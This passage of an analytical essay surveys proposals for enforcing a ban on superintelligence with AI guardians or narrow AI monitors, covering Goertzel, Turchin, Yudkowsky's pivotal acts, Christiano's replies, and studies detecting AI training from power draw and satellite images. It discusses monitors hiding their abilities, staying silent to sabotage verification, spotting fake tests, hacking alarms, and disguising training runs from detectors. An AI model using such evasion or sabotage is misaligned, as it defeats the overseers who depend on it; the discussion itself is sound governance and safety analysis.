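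The advantage also depends on how the AI works. Goertzel expected the first AGI to have goals that its designers had written explicitly, as in OpenCog, and thought turning such a system into a guardian would not be too hard. He admitted that it might be harder with an AI closely modelled on the human brain, if its designers barely understood how it worked. Today's leading models have the same drawback, since nobody can write a chosen goal into their weights. They are therefore poor candidates for his guardian by his own standard. Goertzel and Pitt also point out that giving a system explicit goals does not guarantee it will pursue them.

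Goertzel finds it "wholly implausible" that a guardian would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. Five months later, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that it was unclear whether a guardian would be easier to build than a self-improving AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. Both statements could be true, but the later one matters more for enforcing a ban, because a reckless project doesn't need to make its AI friendly and so could finish before the guardian is ready.

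Like Turchin and colleagues, Goertzel thinks installing the guardian would take something like a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011, or one party would have to install it without asking anyone else. Its developers might also secretly make it obey only them. Goertzel thinks they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password. He adds, probably rightly, that an open, international project would reduce the danger, but it would also give every rival the code.

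Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that the guardian "seems to have promise" but that it is unclear whether anyone could make it work. They doubt that its goals would be much easier to define than those of an AI with more freedom to act, and they leave it off their list of the most promising proposals. They come close to Goertzel in arguing that if AGIs became part of society and gained great power, humans and narrow AIs could not keep them in line without help from safe AGIs.

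### A ceiling above human level

An ordinary capability ceiling would keep a monitor too weak to build a superintelligence, but Goertzel's guardian would very probably be able to build one. Its makers would have built something more intelligent than themselves, and it should be better at that work than they were. His proposal is therefore safe only if we can rely on the guardian's goals to keep it from ever building a superintelligence.

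The limit on the guardian's intelligence would therefore depend on its own motives. A monitor too weak to design a successor remains too weak even if somebody tampers with its goals. But if Goertzel's guardian lost its inhibition against improving itself, through a design error or because someone removed it, it would already have the intelligence to do so, along with the world's surveillance systems and a great many robots. Its operators would also find it hard to check that the inhibition still held, because a guardian that wanted to improve itself would have a strong reason to hide it. Turchin instead suggests looking for a guardian among narrow AI systems, which would be safe because their abilities are limited.

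## The case for policing with narrow AI

Turchin thinks a self-improving AGI fails ordinary standards of engineering safety, which require a predictable chain reaction in a nuclear reactor and even in a bomb. In his view, nobody can prove such an AGI safe or test it in small steps, so the safe course is not to build one. But he also thinks the world can't do without one. He expects somebody else to build an AGI because no authority can watch every laboratory, and he doubts that anything short of AI-powered control of the whole world could prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics.

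This is why he says that AGI must both exist and not exist. The wording comes from TRIZ, a Soviet method for solving engineering problems, which states a problem as a contradiction and then looks for a design that satisfies both halves. Turchin lists three ways in which an AI could half exist:

- No agency. The AI extends a person's own mind, as Elon Musk hopes to do with Neuralink's brain implants, so there is no separate agent whose goals could conflict with that person's.
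- No artificial component. The AI is an upload, a computer simulation of a particular human brain.
- No general intelligence. The AI solves problems because it has huge amounts of data and other resources, and its reasoning can stay limited.

*Narrow AI Nanny* explores the third.

### Power from records

Turchin calls the systems he has in mind "data-driven". His main example is software from the American company Palantir that searches large databases about people for hidden connections. Police in New Orleans used it to identify potential criminals by their social network activity, and then watched those people more closely.

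Suppose a firm buys 40 AI chips through five shell companies, rents a warehouse and hires two people who used to work at an AI laboratory. Each step looks innocent by itself, but a program with access to the sales, lease and employment records can link them by matching names, addresses and dates. This takes no understanding of machine learning. Giving the program more records would help it find such firms without making it better at designing AI.

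Some of Turchin's other examples are less clearly narrow. He includes simulations of the world that predict what people will do, but admits that nobody is likely to build a perfect one without AGI.

The "AI police" would use such systems to find every person and organisation able to do illegal AI research. Turchin would put monitoring tools in every research centre capable of it and have the system look for early signs of danger. It would also watch for biological and nuclear threats. He says it would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. He worries that a centralised system often has a blind spot at its own centre, and suggests spreading the monitoring among many parties who can all see each other.

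Turchin and colleagues add two safeguards for a data-driven guardian. Its opaque neural nets are meant to prevent it from improving itself, and its enormous size to keep it from leaking onto the internet. Neither safeguard looks strong today, because developers routinely retrain neural nets that nobody understands, and even a model with a trillion weights can fit on an ordinary disk. Nearly all of the safety would therefore have to come from the guardian's lack of general ability.

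### A plan its author does not recommend

The AI police need somebody with the power to install them everywhere. Turchin's plan is for one state to gain that power through narrow AI and then use it to police everyone else. He sets out four steps:

1. Gain a decisive advantage, and know that you have it.
2. Use it to take over the world.
3. Set up the AI police.
4. Ban advanced AI research altogether, or let it advance slowly along some safe path.

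He expects the advantage to come from an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the US National Security Agency or its Chinese equivalent, because these already have the money, sensors and data. Narrow AI might locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, plant cyberweapons in its launch systems, or make missiles and drones much cheaper. The state might not have to fight, since a convincing demonstration could force its rivals to accept inspections. But he thinks any lead would last no more than a year.

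The state would also have to know how far ahead it was. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that it already had the secret of the atomic bomb, which left the United States unsure of its lead. Turchin therefore wants the surveillance to come first. His model is the Allied codebreaking machine of the Second World War, whose operators could tell they were ahead because the Axis powers didn't switch to harder codes.

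Turchin describes this as what a hypothetical "rational" agent would do, not as a recommendation, and says it "could be both dangerous and immoral". The state would in effect be starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage, and if it had misjudged its lead, it could cause a world war. Victory could produce a global totalitarian government, or a corrupt one that ran the system for private profit. He also thinks a state that tried this would more likely be pursuing nationalist aims than trying to prevent superintelligence.

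He would much rather see countries set up a United Nations committee for preventing global risks. He thinks this is unlikely unless a visible threat, such as an approaching asteroid, frightens them into it, and that even this committee would need AI police. This makes his proposal more useful than the plan suggests, because the policing could be used without the conquest. An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted could replace the plan's first two steps.

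The conquest is also the most outdated part of Turchin's proposal. He based it on the observation that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind, which was a fair description of 2018. The strongest systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, so a state with only narrow AI would probably have no lead. A narrow detector can still be useful, but the people it is meant to detect can now ask a general model to help them hide.

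### An upload as guardian

In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a working draft, Turchin explores using an uploaded human mind to prevent anyone from creating another AI. A carefully chosen volunteer, with years of training in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, would agree to die so that technicians could scan the brain and run it on a computer. Turchin compares the volunteer to an astronaut and offers immortality, some global power and eternal fame "(or hate)" as the reward. He would prefer a council of several different minds to a single ruler.

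His main argument is that an upload already has human values, so nobody has to work out how to write them down. People could follow its reasoning and would recognise its typical failures. He also expects it to struggle to improve itself, because the simulated brain would be about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of tangled code and its working memory would be no larger than a person's. Running it 1,000 times faster would improve its performance only by a factor of roughly log(1000), which is 3 or 7 depending on the base of the logarithm.

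That seems low for work that is mostly thinking. At 1,000 times normal speed, the upload would experience about 2.7 years every day, and its operators could run several copies. A skilled programmer with that much time might well be able to design a superintelligence, which would put the upload above the danger level. Its safety would then depend on its character, much as the safety of Goertzel's guardian depends on its goals.

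Turchin lists many ways that character could fail. People abuse power, suffer from mental illness and have murderous moods, and an upload might come to feel like a prisoner or a slave. He proposes surrounding the upload with narrow AI that records its thoughts, regulates its emotions, rewards useful behaviour and blocks unauthorised copying. But whoever controlled the narrow AI could then also shape what the upload wanted.

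The larger problem is that nobody can make a brain upload. Turchin calls brain uploading "catastrophically lagging" and points out that after 30 years researchers still couldn't model the brain of a nematode worm, although they knew all of its connections. He suggests building a simplified model of the mind instead, part by part, and training it to behave like a person. He concedes that if the model were too simple and effective, it would be the kind of universal AI he wants to prevent.

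When Turchin, posting as avturchin, linked to the draft in an online discussion, a reader who had moved from neuroscience to machine learning made a similar objection. The reader thought dangerous self-improving AI was much closer than a useful brain emulation, and that a heavily simplified emulation would no longer be the person everyone had agreed to trust. Turchin himself concludes that uploading would need extra time, and one of the two ways he gives to get it is to have AI police slow down other research. In that case, the upload could only take over from a narrow AI that was already policing research.

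### Many AIs watching one another

Turchin and colleagues rank possible guardians by intelligence, from a surveillance network with very little intelligence of its own up to Goertzel's guardian. A data-driven AI built by a large international project and a network of narrow AIs acting as police fall between the two.

They compare such a net to the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. The net's combined intelligence would exceed that of any one rogue AI, and its members would watch each other as well as everyone else. No member would have to be very capable, which could help keep each below the danger level.

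In its full form, though, the net consists of many superhuman AIs with different goals, which negotiate, trade and jointly police newcomers. Such a net can't enforce a ban on superintelligence, because it requires superintelligence to exist already. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether it would be stable, turn into a war between AIs or end in one AI's dictatorship.

The narrow version avoids this, but its detectors need to make different mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of three detectors misses 20% of forbidden projects. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of those projects (0.2<sup>3</sup>) will get past all three. But if they were trained on the same examples, they may miss the same projects, and the figure could stay close to 20%.

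### Whether a guardian could hide its abilities

One commenter on Roko's LessWrong post *Architects of our own demise* (2023), which called for an end to AI development, listed ways to achieve this. These included using the first AI to set up a global control system, as long as that AI wasn't superintelligent. M. Y. Zuo objected that there was "a decent chance it can disguise itself" as less intelligent than it was. The reply was to build the AI from "a combination of narrow neural nets", each able to detect certain kinds of activity, with no AGI or advanced language model among them.

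This is a good answer for the detectors. A program that labels a power reading "training" or "not training" has no plans to conceal, and its makers can measure how often it is right.

The case for narrow AI is less complete when applied to the whole guardian, because somebody has to combine the alerts and decide what to do. If a general model does that, Zuo's objection applies to that model. If people do it, the regime still depends on having enough of them. Operators would also be tempted to give the tools more freedom over time. Turchin and colleagues cite the writer Gwern's argument that a tool usually becomes more efficient when it can act on its own, so a collection of narrow services could gradually turn into an agent.

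### What narrow detectors can find

Evidence suggests that very simple systems can do some of this work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their detector uses only 30 features of the signal and is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

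Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried the same thing with a slow meter for a whole building. About once a second, large training runs alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. Their algorithm, borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, follows that rhythm as it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also took about two to nearly four times as much compute to reach the same result. However, all the power data was simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues stress that the method detects a regular rhythm rather than training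 itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle would set it off.

Both methods need access to a site that inspectors already know about. For hidden sites, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s. At a tenth of that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or supermarket's. Infrared satellites may help, since a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. Records can partly make up for this. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies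 that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

Narrow AI systems can already help to find chips, heat and purchases, at least on a large scale. Software can also map contacts between people, though Turchin gives no figures for how often such systems flag the wrong person.

Narrow detectors do worse against disguises they weren't trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising AI training, each time training the detector on three and testing it on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four. The other disguise scatters small updates to a few added weights among long stretches of inference. The detection rate for it was lower and much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 48–88%. Detection rose to at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that looks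 for a brief dip in power during each update. The improvement came from people who understood how training works and knew what the disguise was meant to hide.

### Judging an unfamiliar idea

A new research idea is harder to detect, because it may leave no physical trace. A text classifier can flag papers that resemble known work on making AI more capable, but an important idea might not resemble any of that work. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, mainly reported better results in machine translation. A narrow system trained on earlier papers might have classified it as translation research and failed to flag it.

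Turchin doesn't explain how the AI police would handle such a case. He says they should find people engaged in illegal research, which assumes that someone can already tell which research is illegal. The fourth step of his plan makes this harder, since letting AI advance "via some safe path" requires deciding which paths are safe.

A regime could avoid some of these judgements by banning whole categories of research and tracking researchers, as Scher and colleagues propose. Narrow AI suits that approach, because it can notice that three known experts have stopped publishing and moved to the same town without understanding their work. But officials would also forbid a lot of harmless research. Judging ideas individually would require a system that understands AI research, and such a system might also be able to do the research.

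According to Turchin, any government that wins control through narrow AI faces a version of this problem. It may fail to foresee new dangers without more advanced AI, but if it adopts more advanced AI, it faces the control problem again at a new level.

How soon this dilemma becomes serious depends on how quickly new methods appear. If the ban stopped AI research, narrow detectors might stay useful for decades, but they are worst at finding secret research. The government could keep its AI narrow and have human experts update it, as Gargiulo and Kulp did when they added their rule about the dip in power, but this works only for disguises that an expert has already discovered.

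## The case that no AI is both strong enough and safe enough

A government that found its narrow detectors inadequate might try a more capable AI. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because any AI strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI would be dangerous itself. He argued this in 2022, in points 4 to 9 of a list of reasons he expected AGI to kill everyone.

He was writing about what the first company to build an AGI could do in the short time before its competitors built their own, not about a treaty. Parts of his argument depend on that setting and are weaker when states do the enforcing.

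### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean an action that prevents everyone else from building a world-destroying AI. He thinks somebody has to perform one because voluntary restraint would only delay such an AI. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the first group becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. Even if all the leading groups held back, he thinks weaker ones would eventually gain the same ability unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

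The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the list point by point in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), found this the least convincing part. Some AI advances arrive in several places at once, as image generators did, but other good ideas have gone unused for years even after their inventors tried to tell everyone. He also doubted that rivals would be competent enough to steal an AGI and use it.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which most AI runs. An AGI would design microscopic machines that find and destroy every GPU in the world. He uses this as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to perform a pivotal act, and doesn't recommend doing it. If it weren't an overestimate, he reasons, destroying the GPUs would be the easiest pivotal act and therefore the right one. He also tests safety proposals by asking whether they would still work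 on an AI able to shut down every GPU on Earth. In a comment on AI researcher Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he added that he had wanted to be frank about how frightening such acts are, since vague plans sound less scary than they should.

The argument depends heavily on the word "mild". Finding and destroying every chip without any government's permission is a far bigger task than inspecting chips that owners have had to register. If states do most of the work, the AI could have much less to do than the example suggests.

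### The dilemma

Yudkowsky says there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI is both strong enough to stop all the others and weak enough to be passively safe. A passively safe AI is harmless whatever its goals because it can't do much. A sponge is also passively safe, he says, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He doesn't count anything that people could do today as a pivotal weak act, since nobody would need to wait for AI to do it.

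For a monitor, this makes a dilemma:

- If the monitor is weak enough to be passively safe, a determined group of people could do the same things without it. People have not managed to stop AI development so far, so adding the monitor won't stop it either.
- If the monitor can defeat rivals who are about as able as its owners, it can also defeat its owners, because their safeguards are no better than the rivals' defences.

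If both halves hold, the floor is at least as high as the danger level and the safe window is closed.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI can't be limited to the skills it needs, because the best algorithms for a useful task also work on tasks we would rather it couldn't do. For example, nobody can build a program that drives red cars but not blue ones. So the owners would have to run a system that could kill everyone, or make itself more dangerous, and rely on its design to keep it from doing so. He compares this to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators keep it stable.

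The comparison with cars is reasonable for a general model but doesn't fit narrow detectors. Driving a red car and driving a blue car are the same task, but recognising the power use of a training run has little in common with designing a new AI, which Gargiulo and Kulp's detector will never do. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that such a detector is no better than a sponge, which leads back to the first half of the dilemma.

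### What a million cheap watchers would add

The first half covers only what an AI can do, and leaves out how much it costs and how many copies can run at once. Any literate adult can check a shipping record against a sales record, but no state could hire a million people to do it day and night. A million cheap AI monitors could. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, makes a more general version of this point. He expects the speed and low cost of AI to transform the world well before AI understands most of it better than people do.

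If a state mainly lacks information, a weak AI that supplies it could make a ban work that would otherwise fail, because the state already has police, courts and an air force to enforce it. Yudkowsky could reply that detecting violations doesn't stop them. That would be a good reply to a company acting alone, which would have no way to act on the alerts.

Using many monitors can also add to the danger. If they are copies of a general model, somebody could reassign them all to designing a superintelligence, and a million mediocre researchers might get further than one. A million programs that can only compare shipping records would be no help with that, so the reply is strongest for monitors with a single narrow skill.

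Mowshowitz had a different doubt about the first half. He saw no reason why people couldn't do the dangerous thinking themselves and carry out a pivotal act without any AGI. Yudkowsky took the failure of many searches for an easy pivotal act as evidence that none exists. Mowshowitz considered this weak evidence, because the searchers may all share blind spots, and anyone who found such an act would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. He still mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that weak systems would not be enough.

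A commenter on Critch's post raised a problem that applies even to cheap monitors. The commenter argued that computers must do most of the monitoring because people can't, and that a computer able to recognise a rogue AI is probably complex enough for that AI to hack. The AI could then suppress the alarm until it was out of reach. Another commenter thought engineers could already build systems that nobody can effectively hack, by using code that can't be changed, very few inputs and three computers that vote on every result. That design would suit a power meter, but it is much harder to apply to a detector that takes in data from suspicious machines and needs constant updates to keep up with new disguises. However, the worry mostly concerns AIs that are already superhuman hackers, and a successful ban would stop projects before they produced one.

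### An AI that is useful but cannot outwit its overseers

The second half of the dilemma assumes that the rivals are about as capable as the monitor's owners. This is true when one leading AI company tries to stop the others. But a regime led by the United States and China would mostly face smugglers, small companies and weaker states, and a monitor that could catch them might not be able to defeat the American and Chinese governments. The assumption becomes realistic again if one of those two governments cheats.

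Owners also have advantages over their own AI that they don't have over a rival. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), calls AIs "white boxes" because their makers can read and change every number inside them. She argues that training would almost certainly make a secret plan to kill people less likely, since such a plan doesn't help the AI earn good ratings. This seems too confident, because an AI that intended to misbehave only when nobody was checking might earn equally good ratings, and its makers can read every number without knowing what the numbers mean. But owners can also erase an AI's memory, compare the answers of separate copies and cut the power.

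These advantages suggest a middle band in which an AI is capable enough to be useful but not to outwit the people overseeing it. Christiano defended a similar view. He thought Yudkowsky had probably underestimated how useful AI would become before it was catastrophically dangerous. He expected AIs to propose ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes, at first in a small way, well before they could double the pace of AI research. He also expected AIs to get better at improving themselves gradually, so he denied that there was a critical point at which they become smart enough to do it.

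Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano replied that an AI with a human-like mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion at about the same time, and that either could come first. Developers could make research more likely to come first by training the AI mainly on research, giving it suitable tools and having many copies work together. He added that in almost every field, checking work is much easier for people than producing it, so overseers don't have to be as capable as the AI.

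So far, events fit Christiano's picture fairly well. AI tools already help with many parts of AI development and have not caused a catastrophe. But none of them has performed a pivotal act, so Yudkowsky could still be right about what such an act would require.

Using this reply to defend a monitor raises a more serious difficulty. Christiano asked whether AI could help people before it could overpower them, and much of the help he had in mind was research on alignment, the problem of making AIs pursue the goals their makers intend. He expected the same systems to speed up AI development too. An AI that is excellent at research but poor at manipulation could fall within Christiano's middle band, because it might never outwit its overseers, and still be above the danger level, because a thief or a disloyal official could order it to design a superintelligence.

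A suppression regime would want an AI that is good at spotting forbidden work and poor at research. Christiano argues that training an AI on research can make it better at research than at persuasion. If so, training one on detection might make it better at detection than at research.

Checking an AI's work is also less helpful when the AI is a monitor than when it is a researcher. If a monitor reports a secret data centre in a warehouse, an inspector can go and look, but if it reports nothing, nobody knows that there is anything to check. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, a misaligned AI used to protect a verification system might sabotage it if that served its own goals, and staying silent would be an easy way to do so. Inspectors could test the monitor with fake violations, though a sufficiently capable monitor might recognise them as tests.

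Someone also has to stop AI development inside the middle band, and AI may pass through that band quickly. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there are probably no strong technical barriers around human level. He thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. After a reader objected, he withdrew his claim that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete while still worse than people in many ways. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought the hard part would be stopping at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. A regime is in a better position to stop there than a company in a race, because it would have outlawed the race. It would still need to measure how close its monitor was to the upper edge of the band.

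### One act or many

Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. In his view, aligned AIs could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and showing convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat. He also objects that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers by force would be powerful enough to rule the world, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. He thinks persuading governments to adopt the same restrictions would be an unusual success, but he gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

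Critch had made a related objection in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), arguing that planning to shut down all other AGI projects by force harms the institutions that adopt the plan. In his second post he explains that such a plan would frighten other laboratories into racing to build AGI first. A company with this plan would also have to employ people willing to attack others for the greater good, and its chief executive might well wonder when those employees would turn on the company.

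Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no pivotal weak acts. He proposes instead that several states and companies produce the same outcome in separate steps. He imagines an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and whether this "world global dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens.

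Those questions are fair, and dividing the work among many institutions weakens the dilemma without answering them. A single AI that has to find every rival, defeat it and keep it from recovering must be extremely capable. If inspectors, courts and armies do most of this, the AI may only have to identify where they should look.

### Aligning a superintelligence first

Some people think no AI is both strong enough to help enforce a ban and safe enough to use, or that the range of capability where both hold is too narrow to use. They disagree about what to do instead. One option is to build an aligned superintelligence and let it enforce the ban.

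*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* ends with a short story, the third of three futures it presents as plausible but not as its main predictions. In the 2030s, an American company builds an AI that can automate AI development. The company uses it to solve all the key technical problems of alignment while raising its abilities to a superhuman level. The AI then sets up a global monitoring regime that prevents misaligned AI but gives people democratic access to advanced AI. Its ideas for verification are much better than the paper's own, but using them still requires political support, a lot of trust and time for research.

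A guardian like this would be far above the danger level, and only its goals would keep people safe. Goertzel relied on his guardian's goals too, but he wanted it to delay superintelligence. In this story superintelligence already exists and the monitoring only keeps out misaligned rivals, so the plan is an alternative to a ban and can't enforce one.

It also does nothing to stop somebody else from building a misaligned superintelligence in the years before the company succeeds. According to the paper, verification will probably be much harder by then. Security experts define today's most dangerous hacking operations as roughly the work of 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion. Once AIs match human experts, the paper suggests, a top-priority state operation might have the equivalent of 100,000 people.

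Yudkowsky's main objection is that nobody is on course to solve alignment in time, even by a lenient standard. Mowshowitz summarises that standard as an AI carrying out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people.

### Banning superintelligence while people can still enforce the ban

Yudkowsky now argues for a ban that states would enforce by ordinary means. He and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's website, a group of chips has to be very large to be dangerous with the algorithms of August 2025, so states could easily find all such sites and inspect them regularly. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same website, accepts that some countries might be reckless enough to go ahead anyway, and therefore calls for real monitoring and enforcement.

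This seems to reflect a change in Yudkowsky's view of the politics. In 2022 he wrote that "we can't just 'decide not to build AGI'", but he made an exception for a worldwide halt in both hardware and software, which is roughly what the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is designed to achieve. At the time, he expected every known pivotal act to remain too extreme for public debate. By April 2026 he was arguing for state action in an essay called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

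The questions he put to Critch also apply to this plan. He has answered the one about violence, and Belrose quotes him as saying that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

This conclusion is consistent with the dilemma, because states are the determined group of people who could do the job without AI. But according to the book's website, a monitoring regime can't last forever, and if Yudkowsky is right, no safe AI will be able to replace the human inspectors if the job becomes too hard for them. The ban therefore has to provide time for something else, which for Scher and colleagues is learning how to develop superintelligence safely.

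### The police-state objection

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, thinks people should not attempt a lasting ban. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Such a ban might begin as a temporary one. Barnett's example is the moratorium Germany declared after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, which was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to phase out all nuclear power.

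Barnett expects a long ban to require something like a world government, because a country that broke it could become immensely rich. He points out that governments can't get rid of tax havens despite a strong common interest in doing so, and that the reward for building advanced AI would be much larger. If some countries refused to join, the others might have to go to war with them.

Barnett also expects human-level AI to become very cheap to train. From an estimate of the human brain's computation, he reasons that about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP should eventually be enough, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, three or four halvings would bring the price back down within about a decade. Better algorithms reduce the cost too. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given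 result in computer vision halved every nine months, a rate that would cut it 10,000-fold in ten years. Because this progress comes largely from small experiments and published ideas, he thinks stopping it would require a worldwide police force that suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

If Barnett's estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is right, it is a serious problem for Scher and colleagues, who set their limit for legal training at the same number. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to declare, could reach it in two years. But the estimate assumes much better methods than anyone has today, and a ban on research is supposed to prevent people from finding them.

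The same goes for his rates of progress, which come from a world where companies could spend as much as they liked on chips and algorithms. A ban would slow progress in both, though nobody knows by how much. Barnett's own examples also show that a long stop doesn't always require a police state. American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly, by his account, because regulators could keep adding restrictions. But nuclear power is easier to restrict than AI, because nobody can copy a power station or run one at home.

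Belrose doubts that a global pause is achievable. She thinks even a successful one would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny more likely, which she regards as itself an existential catastrophe. She also expects enforcement to become harder as hardware gets smaller and cheaper. If chips kept improving at their recent rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Ending the pause suddenly would then cause an abrupt jump in AI capabilities. She was criticising proposals that leave hardware research alone, so her argument about hardware applies less to the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would ban work on better AI chips.

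Cheap AI watchers make the police-state objection more serious. Barnett quotes a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. A computer interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send a drone or the police. The AI in this scenario only has to recognise suspicious behaviour, so it could be well below the danger level. Such a monitor might fit inside the safe window and still create a regime that few people would accept.

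Better technology might not solve this. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that there is no known technical way to block only the excessively risky uses of computers while protecting privacy and freedom for nearly all the others. Its author, a specialist who advised the American government on chip export controls, had spent many months looking for one. The essay still accepts that some controls on AI chips are justified.

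Alexander is less worried, at least about chip rules. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he recalls a story about a Washington insider who found Silicon Valley infuriating to work with, because whenever he proposed a regulation he thought was obvious, people from the technology industry told him that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. Alexander and Barnett could both be right, since Alexander was defending a ten-year delay and Barnett thinks a police state becomes necessary only if a ban has to last more than a few decades.

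Barnett agrees that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he saw no strong evidence that it was. He pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to understand and follow most of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, although earlier writers had expected human values to be very hard to give to a machine. Yudkowsky supports a ban because he thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe, so the two would probably still disagree about a ban even if they agreed on how hard it would be to enforce.

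## How many places must be watched, and how fast the number grows

The plan to enforce a ban with chip controls and human inspectors works because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few places have that many. If better methods reduce the number of chips needed, more places must be watched, perhaps more than people can manage.

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his model of a ban is the draft agreement he helped Scher write. (Matthew Barnett, who argued against a lasting ban, is a different person.) Peter Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse.

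### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a given capability takes each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly factor that range from 3 to 60.

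The lowest estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The highest estimate comes from Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

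For each of several scores on an index of AI tests, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The lines showed the compute needed for a given score falling by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year. The weighted average was 57, which he rounds to 60, and the median was 16. He forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 200.

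In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of the post, a critic objected that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. The critic also suspected that two unusually wasteful models were inflating the average. When Scher removed them, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought 3 was too low, and predicted that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

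Ho has also moved up from 3. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He gives several reasons why the estimates differ so much:

- **Little data.** Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a rate of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million times a year.
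- **Better data.** Much of the gain probably comes from cleaner training text and from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the compute.
- **Scale.** Some methods save more compute the larger the run, so part of what looks like a stream of new ideas may be a few old ideas paying off as companies spend more.
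- **Tests.** Developers may train models to do well on the tests themselves, which exaggerates progress.

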